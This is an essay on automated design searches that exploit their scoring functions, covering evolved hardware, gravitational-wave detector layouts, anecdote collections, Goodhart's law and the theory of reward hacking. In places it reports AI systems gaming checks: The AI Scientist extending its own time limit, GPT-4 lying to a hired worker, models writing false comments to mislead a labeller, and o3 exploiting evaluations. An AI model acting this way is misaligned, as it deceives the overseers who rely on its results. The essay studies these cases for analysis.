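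The search started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, whose smallest version had up to 187 adjustable settings. With suitable settings, unwanted parts become transparent, and the grid can turn into almost any layout, including LIGO's. A program adjusted about a thousand grids in parallel, choosing better ones more often for further improvement. This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The score rewarded sensitivity across a chosen range of frequencies and penalized designs that put too much laser power through the optical components or onto the light detectors.

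The search also exploited this score. A simulator cannot calculate the sensitivity at every frequency, so it samples only some of them. When the researchers sampled too few, the program produced detectors that had very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies and would have been nearly useless at all others. Sampling 100 frequencies stopped this.

For a fair comparison, the researchers optimised the settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, for each frequency range without changing its layout. They report 50 layouts that beat it, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. The best layout for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge was 5.3 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager at its best frequency and 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so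 it could observe about 69 times as many events. For supernovae, the average improvement was only 1.6 times.

These figures include quantum noise and fluctuations of the laser, but not thermal noise, the tiny random motion of the mirrors' coatings. The researchers calculated thermal noise separately after simplifying three of the layouts, and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. The search had allowed cavities as short as 10 cm, in which the light falls on a small spot on each mirror and the coating's motion averages out less well. The researchers raised the minimum length to 5 metres and optimised the layouts again. The general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies.

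Krenn and colleagues also tested how accurately the detectors would have to be built. They changed one component at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then readjusted everything an operator could adjust, such as laser power. For most components, the readjustment recovered most of the lost sensitivity. When they changed all the components at once by smaller random amounts, the sensitivity fell, though in their view not unreasonably. They ran these tests after the search, whereas the antenna group had included manufacturing errors in the score, and they suggest including such errors in future searches.

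Rana Adhikari, who led the work on optimising LIGO in the 2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the first designs looked like "alien things" and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had proposed them. The researchers removed every part that made little difference and then spent months working out what the rest did. In one design, light passes through an extra three-kilometre cavity before it reaches the detector. This resembles a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about it. That is far less than the improvements by factors of 4 or 5 in the simulations, but his estimate is for the existing machine.

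Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the headline's claim that the experiments "work" is true of them only in simulation, though it is true of the entanglement experiment in Nanjing. Research on the detectors continues at the design stage. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains surrogate models to help with the search, and *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes the next generation of observatories as proposals at various stages of development.

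### A rewritten circuit in Google's chips

Google's AlphaEvolve changed an arithmetic circuit that the company intended to manufacture. The circuit is in the part of a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip, that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for specifying chips, and removed bits that the calculation did not need. For example, if the sum at some point in a circuit can never exceed 1,000, ten bits are enough to hold it, and using sixteen wastes space and power.

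Novikov and colleagues announced in May 2025 that the change went into the design of an upcoming TPU after passing checks that the circuit still did the same job. The chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Software used later in chip design independently found the same saving, so this edit probably made little difference to the finished chip. The result is better evidence that a language model can safely edit a real circuit than that it can discover something engineers' tools would miss.

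Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, made a stronger claim in a May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve from Novikov and colleagues. He said the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. It is unclear from the update whether this is the 2025 circuit, and neither announcement includes a figure for the space or power saved. Google also says it now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing TPUs.

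A counterintuitive arithmetic circuit is much easier to trust than a counterintuitive way to run a tokamak, because engineers can check that the new circuit gives the same answers as the circuit it replaces. A computer can test a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers on all 65,536 possible inputs. For larger circuits, engineers can often use formal methods to prove that the answers match. Both methods check only the logic, so speed and power consumption still need separate analysis and measurement.

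### Who noticed, and what the score left out

| Design | Who recognised the surprise or problem | Main check | Missing from the score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ST5 antenna | Mission staff, when the orbit changed | Chamber test | Directions near the axis | Built, replaced before launch |
| Second ST5 antenna | Nobody needed to | Chamber test and flight qualification | Nothing known | Flew in 2006 |
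| First tokamak controller | Physicists who ran the machine | Trial on the real tokamak | Mechanical strain | Used, then withdrawn |
| 10-dimensional state | Krenn | Explanation from known physics | Nothing known | Principle demonstrated in 2019 |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | The researchers themselves | Separate noise and tolerance calculations | Thermal noise, building errors | Simulation only |
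| TPU circuit of 2025 | Chip designers | Check that its function was unchanged | Nothing known about its function | In the design of a TPU |

A design's strangeness was a poor guide to its quality. Experts found the antenna, the 10-dimensional state and the detector layouts odd, but rightly kept them all. The only design they had to give up was a control strategy that had stabilised a real plasma. Each decision depended on information that was not in the score, such as a measurement in a chamber, a published experiment from 1991 or the physicists' knowledge of what the coils could withstand.

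Measurement and explanation can partly replace each other. NASA could build the antenna cheaply and measure it from every direction, so nobody had to understand its bends. A new gravitational-wave detector would take years to build before anyone could measure its sensitivity, and no one is likely to pay for that based only on a simulator's score. The months that Adhikari and his colleagues spent understanding their designs therefore partly took the place of testing a prototype. Krenn says more generally, in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done".

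An engineer can leave predictions and habits out of an automated search but has to include the limits that prevent damage, preferably as limits on the damage itself. Writing every piece of expert knowledge into Krenn's search would have spoiled it, because that knowledge included an incorrect limit of nine dimensions. This limit was a prediction about what the search could achieve, and ignoring it did no harm. In the tokamak episode, however, the physicists' rule protected a machine that they could not easily replace. A rule that caps the force on the tokamak's coils, for example, would still let a controller use them gently, whereas a rule that bans the coils would also rule out any harmless version of the new strategy.

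## What collections of anecdotes can and cannot prove

The tokamak story comes from one man's recollection on a podcast. Many other well-known cases also come from researchers' recollections, and most people probably learn of them from one of three collections. The collections are good evidence that many kinds of search program produce unintended solutions, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens. Some of the stories have also changed in retelling.

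### How the collections came about

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists for researchers who run evolution on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 accounts for a "greatest hits" collection, which a journal published in 2020. The scientists who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts have a named witness. Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as "fact-checked", but they mention no check beyond contacting the original scientists.

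Dharna and colleagues posted a similar call on social media for their 2026 collection of 26 accounts. They also wrote directly to researchers who might have a story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. Ten accounts come from published interviews, papers and posts. The other 16 contain new first-hand material, though some of them add details to events that were already public. The supplement gives a source for every story, but not the number of submissions.

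Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind has kept a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, since 2018. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition. Most entries link to a paper or video, but some have weaker sources. One entry, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors, cites only a Twitter post.

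The three collections overlap. In a 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, 12 of the first 52 entries came from Lehman and colleagues, and at least five of the 26 accounts from 2026 were already on it, so adding the three totals would count many events twice.

### How many of the stories concern engineering

Most of the accounts are about games or simulated bodies:

| Collection | Accounts | Games | Creatures and robots, mostly simulated | Engineered products and equipment | Other |
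|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 32 | 3 | 19 | 6 (19%) | 4 |
| Dharna and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 3 | 3 (12%) | 8 |
| Krakovna's list, first 52 entries | 52 | 19 | 25 | 6 (12%) | 2 |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement. The six engineering accounts in the first row include repaired software, the lens, the aircraft brakes and a table that somebody built from a design by Peter Bentley's program and used for nearly two decades. The three in the second row are the evolved radio, the tokamak controller and Krenn's quantum experiment. Counting every program as an engineered product would raise the 2026 share considerably.

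The mixture affects which faults appear. A program that learns a video game usually plays the same game afterwards, so it is tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The collections therefore include few failures caused by narrow test conditions, which spoiled many of the evolved circuits. An engineer who used the collections as a checklist would find many examples of wrong objectives and wrong models, but few reminders to test a design on a second chip or at a higher temperature.

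### What the stories establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. A long list of cases is also evidence against the common objection that the engineers in any single case should have closed the loophole. A team would have had to foresee dozens of loopholes, even though each one looks obvious afterwards.

The collections also contain similar exploits from very different methods. Sims's evolved creatures grew tall and fell over, and more than 20 years later a reinforcement learning program that could alter its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Time limits are another example. In one experiment with GenProg, the score limited how much processor time a repaired program could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The AI Scientist, a system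 that uses language models to run experiments and write papers about them, had two hours for each experiment, and when one took too long, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours.

Some of the parallels between anecdotes are weaker than they look. Dharna and colleagues compare a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, and conclude that such unintended solutions are the rule for AI. But both searches were designed to look for ways of moving at every possible level of foot contact, including none, so it is less remarkable that both found a way to move without feet. The solutions were still ingenious, and the researchers had expected the no-contact category to stay empty.

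### Why the stories give no rate

The number of stories in a collection depends on several quantities that nobody has measured:

stories = N × p × d × r

Here N is the number of projects, p is the share that produce an unintended solution, d is the share of those solutions that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed cases that end up in the collection. If half of 10,000 projects produced an unintended solution, and 0.64% of those cases were noticed and included, the collection would hold 32 cases. It would also hold 32 if only 1% of the projects produced one and 32% of those cases were noticed and included.

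The collected cases are not a random sample. The call for the 2026 collection asked for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so the proportion of alarming stories partly reflects the request. People also don't submit stories about runs in which nothing odd happened. Scientific papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers conventionally report their final, successful experiments as if they had done no others, so exploits fixed along the way go unreported.

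Both collections leave out exploits that nobody noticed, many of which probably looked like ordinary engineering. The collections therefore probably overstate how absurd exploits usually look.

A retelling can omit the number of runs even when the original paper reports it, as happened with the evolved radio. Half of Bird and Layzell's 20 runs produced working oscillators, but Dharna and colleagues leave out these successes and describe a search that built a radio instead of an oscillator. Someone who read only their account would think the method had failed.

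Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in this kind of research. They may well be right, but the decades many of them have spent in the field are better evidence for this than the 32 stories. They also suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. This would be useful, but it would not directly measure how often unintended solutions occur. They note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a search will do, so surprise could become rarer while exploits stayed just as frequent.

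### How the tone detector changed in retelling

Thompson's tone detector is a good test of accuracy because popular versions can be compared with a detailed paper. In the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) reported that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output. But Thompson's total of 32 already included the unconnected cells. Later writers apparently added the two numbers, and a version circulating online has 37 logic gates, five of them disconnected.

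Accounts of what Thompson did to those cells have also changed. He only held their outputs constant, which in most cases did little harm. In Davidson's article, he disconnected all five and the circuit stopped working, while in the online version he cut off their power.

Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, attributed the circuit's behaviour to "magnetic flux and quantum weirdness". Thompson had suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling as possible explanations. Every transistor depends on quantum mechanics, but nothing in the paper points to an unusual quantum effect, as one reader objected in the comments. Another commenter wrote that a one-degree change upset the circuit, but it worked perfectly over a ten-degree range.

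The popular claim that the design fails on any other chip may have started as a question in Thompson's paper. He asked whether a circuit that relied on such subtle effects was bound to stop working on another chip of the same type. The test he reported there used another part of the same chip, where the loss was small. Davidson called the moved circuit "unreliable", and later retellings present total failure as a finding. Even on a second chip, the circuit only performed worse.

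Davidson also wrote that the circuit used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed, but that figure does not appear in Thompson's paper.

Nearly all these changes make the story more dramatic, and they could mislead an engineer. Someone who believed the popular version would give up on moving an evolved circuit, although Thompson's circuit adapted after only a little more evolution.

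The collections are less reliable when they retell the work of people who did not contribute to them. Thompson did not co-write the paper by Lehman and colleagues, which presents electromagnetic coupling as established. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the unconnected cells as a single "disconnected logic gate". The 2026 account of the tokamak differs in places from the interview it is based on.

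But a careful collection can also correct a story. Press reports in 2023 said that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Dharna and colleagues checked the technical report and found that researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and relayed the messages. The model did invent the lie it told the worker, that it had a vision impairment.

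### Whether newer models make the problem worse

Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, "supercharge" these failures rather than cure them. "Supercharge" could mean that exploits become more frequent, more harmful or more varied. The main evidence is six stories.

The anecdotes best support the claim that unintended solutions take many forms. In a system called ACES, which aimed to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills, one language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required. In a trial that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that falsely described simple, unrelated code as requiring advanced skills, and the second model labelled the puzzles accordingly. The collection filled up with mislabelled puzzles until the researchers hid the comments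 from the labelling model. Random edits to code would be very unlikely to produce a persuasive false description.

An example from NetHack, a dungeon game, comes closest to showing that a stronger search finds more exploits. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and rewarded it along the way using a language model's assessment of progress. The program was scored as successful in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but the researchers found that it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a random other one, and the scoring code accepted any neighbouring monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led to more thorough exploration. That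 explanation is plausible but rests on a single case.

Another of the six stories partly supports the opposite conclusion, because more relevant human knowledge prevented an exploit. A program trained on many videos of people playing Minecraft exploited a glitch that made an item appear without being crafted. A version with extra training on the first minutes of human games did not, apparently because it had learned the proper method well. The last of the six, in which Claude 3 Opus remarked that a question looked like a test, involves no exploit, as acknowledged in the collection.

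The form of the design may matter as much as the model. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that searches for executable code are probably more prone to exploits than searches for more restricted objects. FunSearch used simple language models, yet it found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to be easier to match. In a much older and very similar case, randomly varied code deleted the files containing the correct answers.

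Anecdotes cannot show whether exploits have become more frequent. Many more people now use language models, so the number of anecdotes would grow even if the rate of exploits per run were falling. The counts for software are mixed. Language models' patches were wrong less often than GenProg's, but exploit rates in Thaman's benchmark varied widely between models.

The six stories also don't show greater harm, since each led to little more than a failed experiment. Of all 26 accounts, the tokamak controller came closest to causing physical damage, and it did not use a foundation model. Better models could still increase the harm by producing exploits that look more convincing. A false comment is harder to spot than a floating panel, and collections would never include the most convincing exploits because nobody would have noticed them.

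### A register with denominators

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to record their projects before they knew how they would turn out. A useful register would ask for the following at the start:

- the task, the scoring function and what a design is allowed to contain;
- the search method, including the version of any language model;
- the number of runs planned;
- the kind of solution the makers expect;
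- the checks they will apply to the winning designs, and how they will choose which winners to check.

Recording the expected solution beforehand would prevent people from deciding afterwards that they had foreseen the actual one. Deciding in advance which winning designs to examine, or picking them at random, would ensure that ordinary-looking designs got the same scrutiny as strange ones.

At the end, the team would also report how many runs it started, finished and abandoned, how many winning designs it checked, and how many of those were sound, faulty or undecided. It would count useful surprises separately from faults. For each fault, it would record the source, how it was found and whether it returned after a repair. It would keep the code, random seeds and designs so that others could check the account.

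Suppose a company registers 200 runs of a bracket search, finishes 180, and builds 60 of the winning designs, chosen at random. If nine of the 60 fail, the estimated failure rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 26%. A collection of anecdotes would probably include only the strangest of the nine failures.

The figure would apply only to that company's brackets and to the faults its checks could detect. Companies with embarrassing results might also decline to take part, so the register would still not be a fair sample of industry. But each entry would at least include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Dharna and colleagues have opened an online repository for further stories, and could start by asking contributors how many runs they did and how many results they inspected.

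## Why picking the best score also picks errors

A company that kept such a register would probably find that its winning brackets fall short of their scores, because a candidate can reach the top of the ranking by being good, by being overrated, or both. For each candidate,

score = true value + error

A design's score is its true value plus an error. The true value is how well the design would perform in use, on the same scale as the score. The error can come from many sources, such as measurement noise or a load the engineer forgot. The design with the highest score usually has both an unusually high true value and an unusually large positive error.

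### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's score overstates its true value on average, even if every candidate's score is right on average. Suppose three brackets are equally good, with a true value of zero, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each bracket's score averages zero, but choosing the highest of the three raises the average to 0.85, and choosing the highest of ten such scores raises it to 1.54.

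The result does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

winner's score − winner's true value

≥ winner's score − best true value of any candidate

≥ truly best candidate's score − its true value

The first inequality holds because the winner's true value cannot exceed the highest true value, and the second holds because no score exceeds the winner's. If scores are right on average, the last line averages zero, so the first line averages zero or more.

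Errors matter less when the candidates differ a lot. Each of three equally good brackets scores highest a third of the time, but if their true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the best one scores highest 73% of the time. An early generation usually mixes good and useless brackets, so a small error rarely changes which ones score highest. Late in a search, the leading candidates may be almost equal, and then which one scores highest depends largely on the errors.

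### From a thousand candidates to a million

Now suppose that true values vary too, and that true values and errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent of each other, the averages are:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
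| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of the winning score is error, however many candidates there are. This is because true values and errors vary equally, so a high score is as likely to come from one as from the other. In general,

expected true value = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

With errors half as large, 80% of the winning score would be true value.

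The larger search is still worth doing in this example because it raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 3.4. But the score becomes a poor guide to which of the leading designs is best. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all candidates and only about 0.25 among the top 0.1%.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to combine each score with what one expected of the design before scoring it. In the example, this means halving every score, which does not change the ranking. The ranking can change, however, if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a conventional bracket scores 4.0 with a typical error of 1, and a strange one scores 4.5 with a typical error of 2. Their expected true values are 2.0 and 0.9, so the engineer should choose the conventional bracket. Ben-Haim raises the difficulty of getting the probabilities that this calculation needs.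 An engineer who has built and measured similar designs can estimate them, but one with an entirely new type of design may have to guess.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that standard confidence intervals are unreliable for an option chosen because it did best.

### Rare, very large errors

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 also triggers a simulator bug that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 1,000 candidates has only a 1% chance of including one that triggers the bug, so the results barely change. Among a million candidates, about ten trigger the bug, and one of them almost always wins. The average winning score is about 22, but the winner's true value is only about 1.1, less than half that of the winner in the search of 1,000.

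Because the bug always adds 20 points, the winner's true value would recover in an even larger search. Among 100 million candidates, about 1,000 would trigger the bug, and the winner would be one of them, with a true value of about 2.3. The true value would not recover if faults came in all sizes, because there would always be a bigger one to find.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a search that accepts only candidates above some score and keeps raising that score. They assumed that errors are independent of true values. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are heavy-tailed and extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the accepted candidates end up no better on average than random ones. If the chance of an extreme error shrinks faster than any exponential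 curve, as with a bell curve, the average true value of accepted candidates keeps rising for as long as better designs exist.

The first outcome can occur even when the score is very accurate. In an example from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed but typically 256 times smaller than the variation in true value. The correlation between score and true value is 0.99999. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value first rises towards 1, then falls sharply back to 0.5, the average of all candidates. For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% is risky when the correlation is 0.99, and that safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

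The solar panels that let light through and the aircraft brakes that overflowed the computer's memory came from rare faults of this type, which produced scores far above what any sound design could get. Most simulator errors are more moderate, such as the 16% differences caused by changing the mesh. None of these theoretical papers measured the distribution of an engineering simulator's errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (learned programs that score the output of language models) and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails.

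An engineer who doesn't know the distribution can reduce the risk by setting a target instead of asking for the maximum. In the example with a million candidates, about 2,300 sound ones and ten faulty ones score above 4. One picked at random from these has a 0.4% chance of being faulty, and its true value averages 2.2, twice that of the highest scorer. The antenna and amplifier searches also aimed for targets, but they did not choose at random, and a search will stop at a faulty design if that is the first it finds that meets the target.

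### The variants of Goodhart's law

Economists know a related problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A common version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens, and divide one of them in two. The examples below apply their categories to automated design:

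| Variant | What goes wrong | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Score is goal plus random noise | Chip-layout software that did better on its five test seeds than on 100 |
| Extremal, model too simple | The search moves to designs for which an approximation is poor | The approximation is accurate only for familiar designs | A surrogate model that recommends walls so thin that they buckle |
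| Extremal, change of regime | Score and goal are related differently beyond some threshold | The search can cross the threshold | Braking forces too large for the computer to store |
| Causal | An action changes the score without improving the goal | Score and goal are correlated, but raising the score does not raise the goal | A program that deleted the correct answers |
| Adversarial | Another party exploits the measure for its own ends | That party has different goals and can respond to the measure | A supplier who tunes parts to pass the buyer's test |

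The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to correct, because Bayesian statistics can allow for it. The extremal variants are harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Readings from ordinary days would not reveal the problem, so a correction based on them would not fix it.

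An evolutionary algorithm that changes code at random has no goals of its own, so the deleted answers are not adversarial in this sense. A language model that reads the checking script and invents numbers to satisfy it is a borderline case. The distinction matters in practice because random edits are unlikely to get past several independent checks at once, while an agent that can read the checks might plan for all of them.

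### When a score cannot be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal, is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two behaviours that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

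Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

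This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average it scores 1.5 points on the owner's measure and 0.5 on the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 point on each, so it does better on the proxy even though the owner prefers the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the robot can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every behaviour the same value. This remains true even among only the behaviours that score well. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. But if the robot is limited to a finite list of behaviours, with at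 least two different ones, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem is about sequences of actions, but a similar argument applies to a bracket with continuously adjustable dimensions. Unless the score and the true value increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the bracket raises the score and lowers the true value. A chip with a fixed number of configuration bits has finitely many possible designs, so a safe proxy exists. But confirming that a particular proxy is safe would require knowing how the designs rank on the true goal, and an engineer who knew that would not need the proxy.

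This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no search would ever find the pair of behaviours it ranks wrongly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard that starts with a reference behaviour and a proxy that correlates with the true goal under that behaviour. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a worse true result than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method produces can meet this standard. The weaker standard is closer to what an engineer needs to know, which is whether the evolved bracket is worse than the one the company already makes. She can find out by building and testing both.

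### Where simulators depart from the theory

Much of this theory treats errors as random, but a simulator's errors are usually systematic. An engineer can reduce measurement noise by repeating a test, whereas rerunning a simulator on the same bracket normally gives the same error.

Similar brackets also have similar errors, so a million slight variations on one bracket have far fewer than a million independent errors, and choosing among them inflates the score less than the table suggests. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to be overrated as underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated, in which case the decision-maker will choose an overrated one. That chance falls to 50% if the errors always match, and the winner's score is then right on average.

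But similar errors can also lead a search towards a fault. Random sampling needs about 100,000 tries to find a fault that affects one candidate in 100,000. An evolutionary search can find it much sooner if designs close to the fault also score slightly too high. Sims's swimmers, for example, could score a little higher with each small increase in how fast they twitched.

The worst errors are those that favour bad designs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the bell-curve example to errors that depend on true value:

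share of a high score that is true value = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is their covariance, which is negative if poor designs tend to be overrated. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −1/4, so every extra 4 points of score lower the expected true value by 1. The structural checkerboards had an error of this type.

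A systematic error in the scoring can cause the highest-scoring design to be a poor one, even without any randomness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards what the program shows. The scoring function was correct except for one constant, which made the user's tastes seem harder to change than they were. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true result. Yet the version with the highest score had a true result of 986, while the best version's was 56,539.

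Constraints can keep a search away from such errors. If an engineer starts from a proven bracket and lets each wall change by at most 10%, most candidates will resemble brackets whose behaviour she knows, and the search is less likely to take the simulator into a new regime. But the search will also miss good designs that are unfamiliar, and even a tight limit doesn't guarantee safety, since a small change can make a thin wall buckle.

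When developers train a language model to score highly, they use a looser constraint, a penalty that grows as the probabilities of the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. If one output is overrated by a million points, a model that produces it once in 1,000 replies raises its average score by 1,000. The other 999 replies stay the same, so the penalty can be tiny and the average true value barely changes. A hard limit on wall thickness excludes extreme brackets altogether, whereas this penalty only makes extreme outputs rare.

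### More search and stronger models

According to the theory, exploitation can increase with search effort. It can also start suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true result improved along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also mention a stronger optimiser that taught a simulated two-legged cheetah to cartwheel, which raised its performance enough to break the simulator.

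In engineering design, there are few measurements, and their results are mixed. In Flynn's study of genetic circuits, more search worsened results on one of two measures and improved them on the other, so the simulator's errors seem to have mattered more than the amount of search.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on rules instead of physical designs. They simulated 32 real sets of regulations, including rules for airline tickets and drug patents, after removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to get the best outcome under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it.

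The trained model found 61% of the known loopholes. The untrained model found 54% when it produced the same number of proposals in one batch. The trained model also did better on 20 invented sets of rules with planted loopholes (52% against 44%), but it did worse on fictional versions of the same rules (52% against 61%). Training therefore gave no consistent advantage over sampling more proposals.

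When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real sets, most scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. A score that levels off therefore doesn't show that the search has stopped finding exploits. The model kept finding loopholes partly because of the set-up, in which each new rule pushed it to look elsewhere. Multiplying the penalties in the score by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. In a smaller test on three sets of rules, keeping the model close to its starting point also made little difference.

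The evidence on model capability is also mixed. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other models, including two from the same family with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. These two found almost equal shares of the loopholes, 51.9% and 51.6%. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and exploited nothing on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9%, but exploited the evaluation in 11.8% of runs. Among the five OpenAI models, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, so a study of only that company's models could have suggested that more capable models exploit more. The comparison across companies suggests that training matters at least as much as capability. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

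Thaman also varied the length of the work by linking up to seven tasks, each needing the previous task's results. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task was the first that the models could not check themselves, because it was graded on hidden data. Thaman suggests this explains the jump, but the chains also became longer at that point, and each model attempted only five chains of each length. Putting the hidden check earlier in some chains would separate the two explanations.

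## Ways to check a design nobody planned

A winning design's high score may be partly due to error, so engineers need to check the design in a way that it hasn't already been tested. They can change the tests, the simulator or the conditions, or try to prove that the design has certain properties. These checks take very different amounts of effort, and each misses some faults that others catch.

### Testing the winner again

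The easiest check is a set of tests that the search never uses. For the pump bracket, each withheld load requires only one more simulation. Withheld tests can reveal a wrong objective if they include something the score left out. They also expose many cases of tampering if the engineer runs them on a separate computer. But tests run in the same simulator as the search share its errors, and withheld tests lose their value if the engineer keeps restarting the search until a bracket passes them.

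Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes circuits that would have failed such tests. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers, and scored it on only some of the 64 possible inputs. The search never found a circuit that worked on all 64, even when the program chose a new random set of inputs in every generation. Evolved square-root circuits were sometimes acceptable, but only when the inputs left out of the scoring tested the least significant digits.

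A second simulator can reveal errors in the first one's model if it does not share them. Two programs that divide the bracket into the same simple blocks will both overrate thin walls. Running a second simulator takes more computing time, many hours a run for the stent, and someone has to set up the problem again. It is better to do this from the original drawings, because copying the first simulator's input file would also copy any mistakes in it. If both engineers work from the same list of loads, a sideways load left off the list will be missing from both simulations.

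A physical prototype tests a design without relying on a simulator. According to Gordon and Bentley, Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits in the simulator SPICE but could not build them, partly because SPICE allowed extremely high currents. Trying to build one would expose this problem immediately. But the simulations also assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C, and testing a prototype only at room temperature would not show whether the circuit depends on that assumption.

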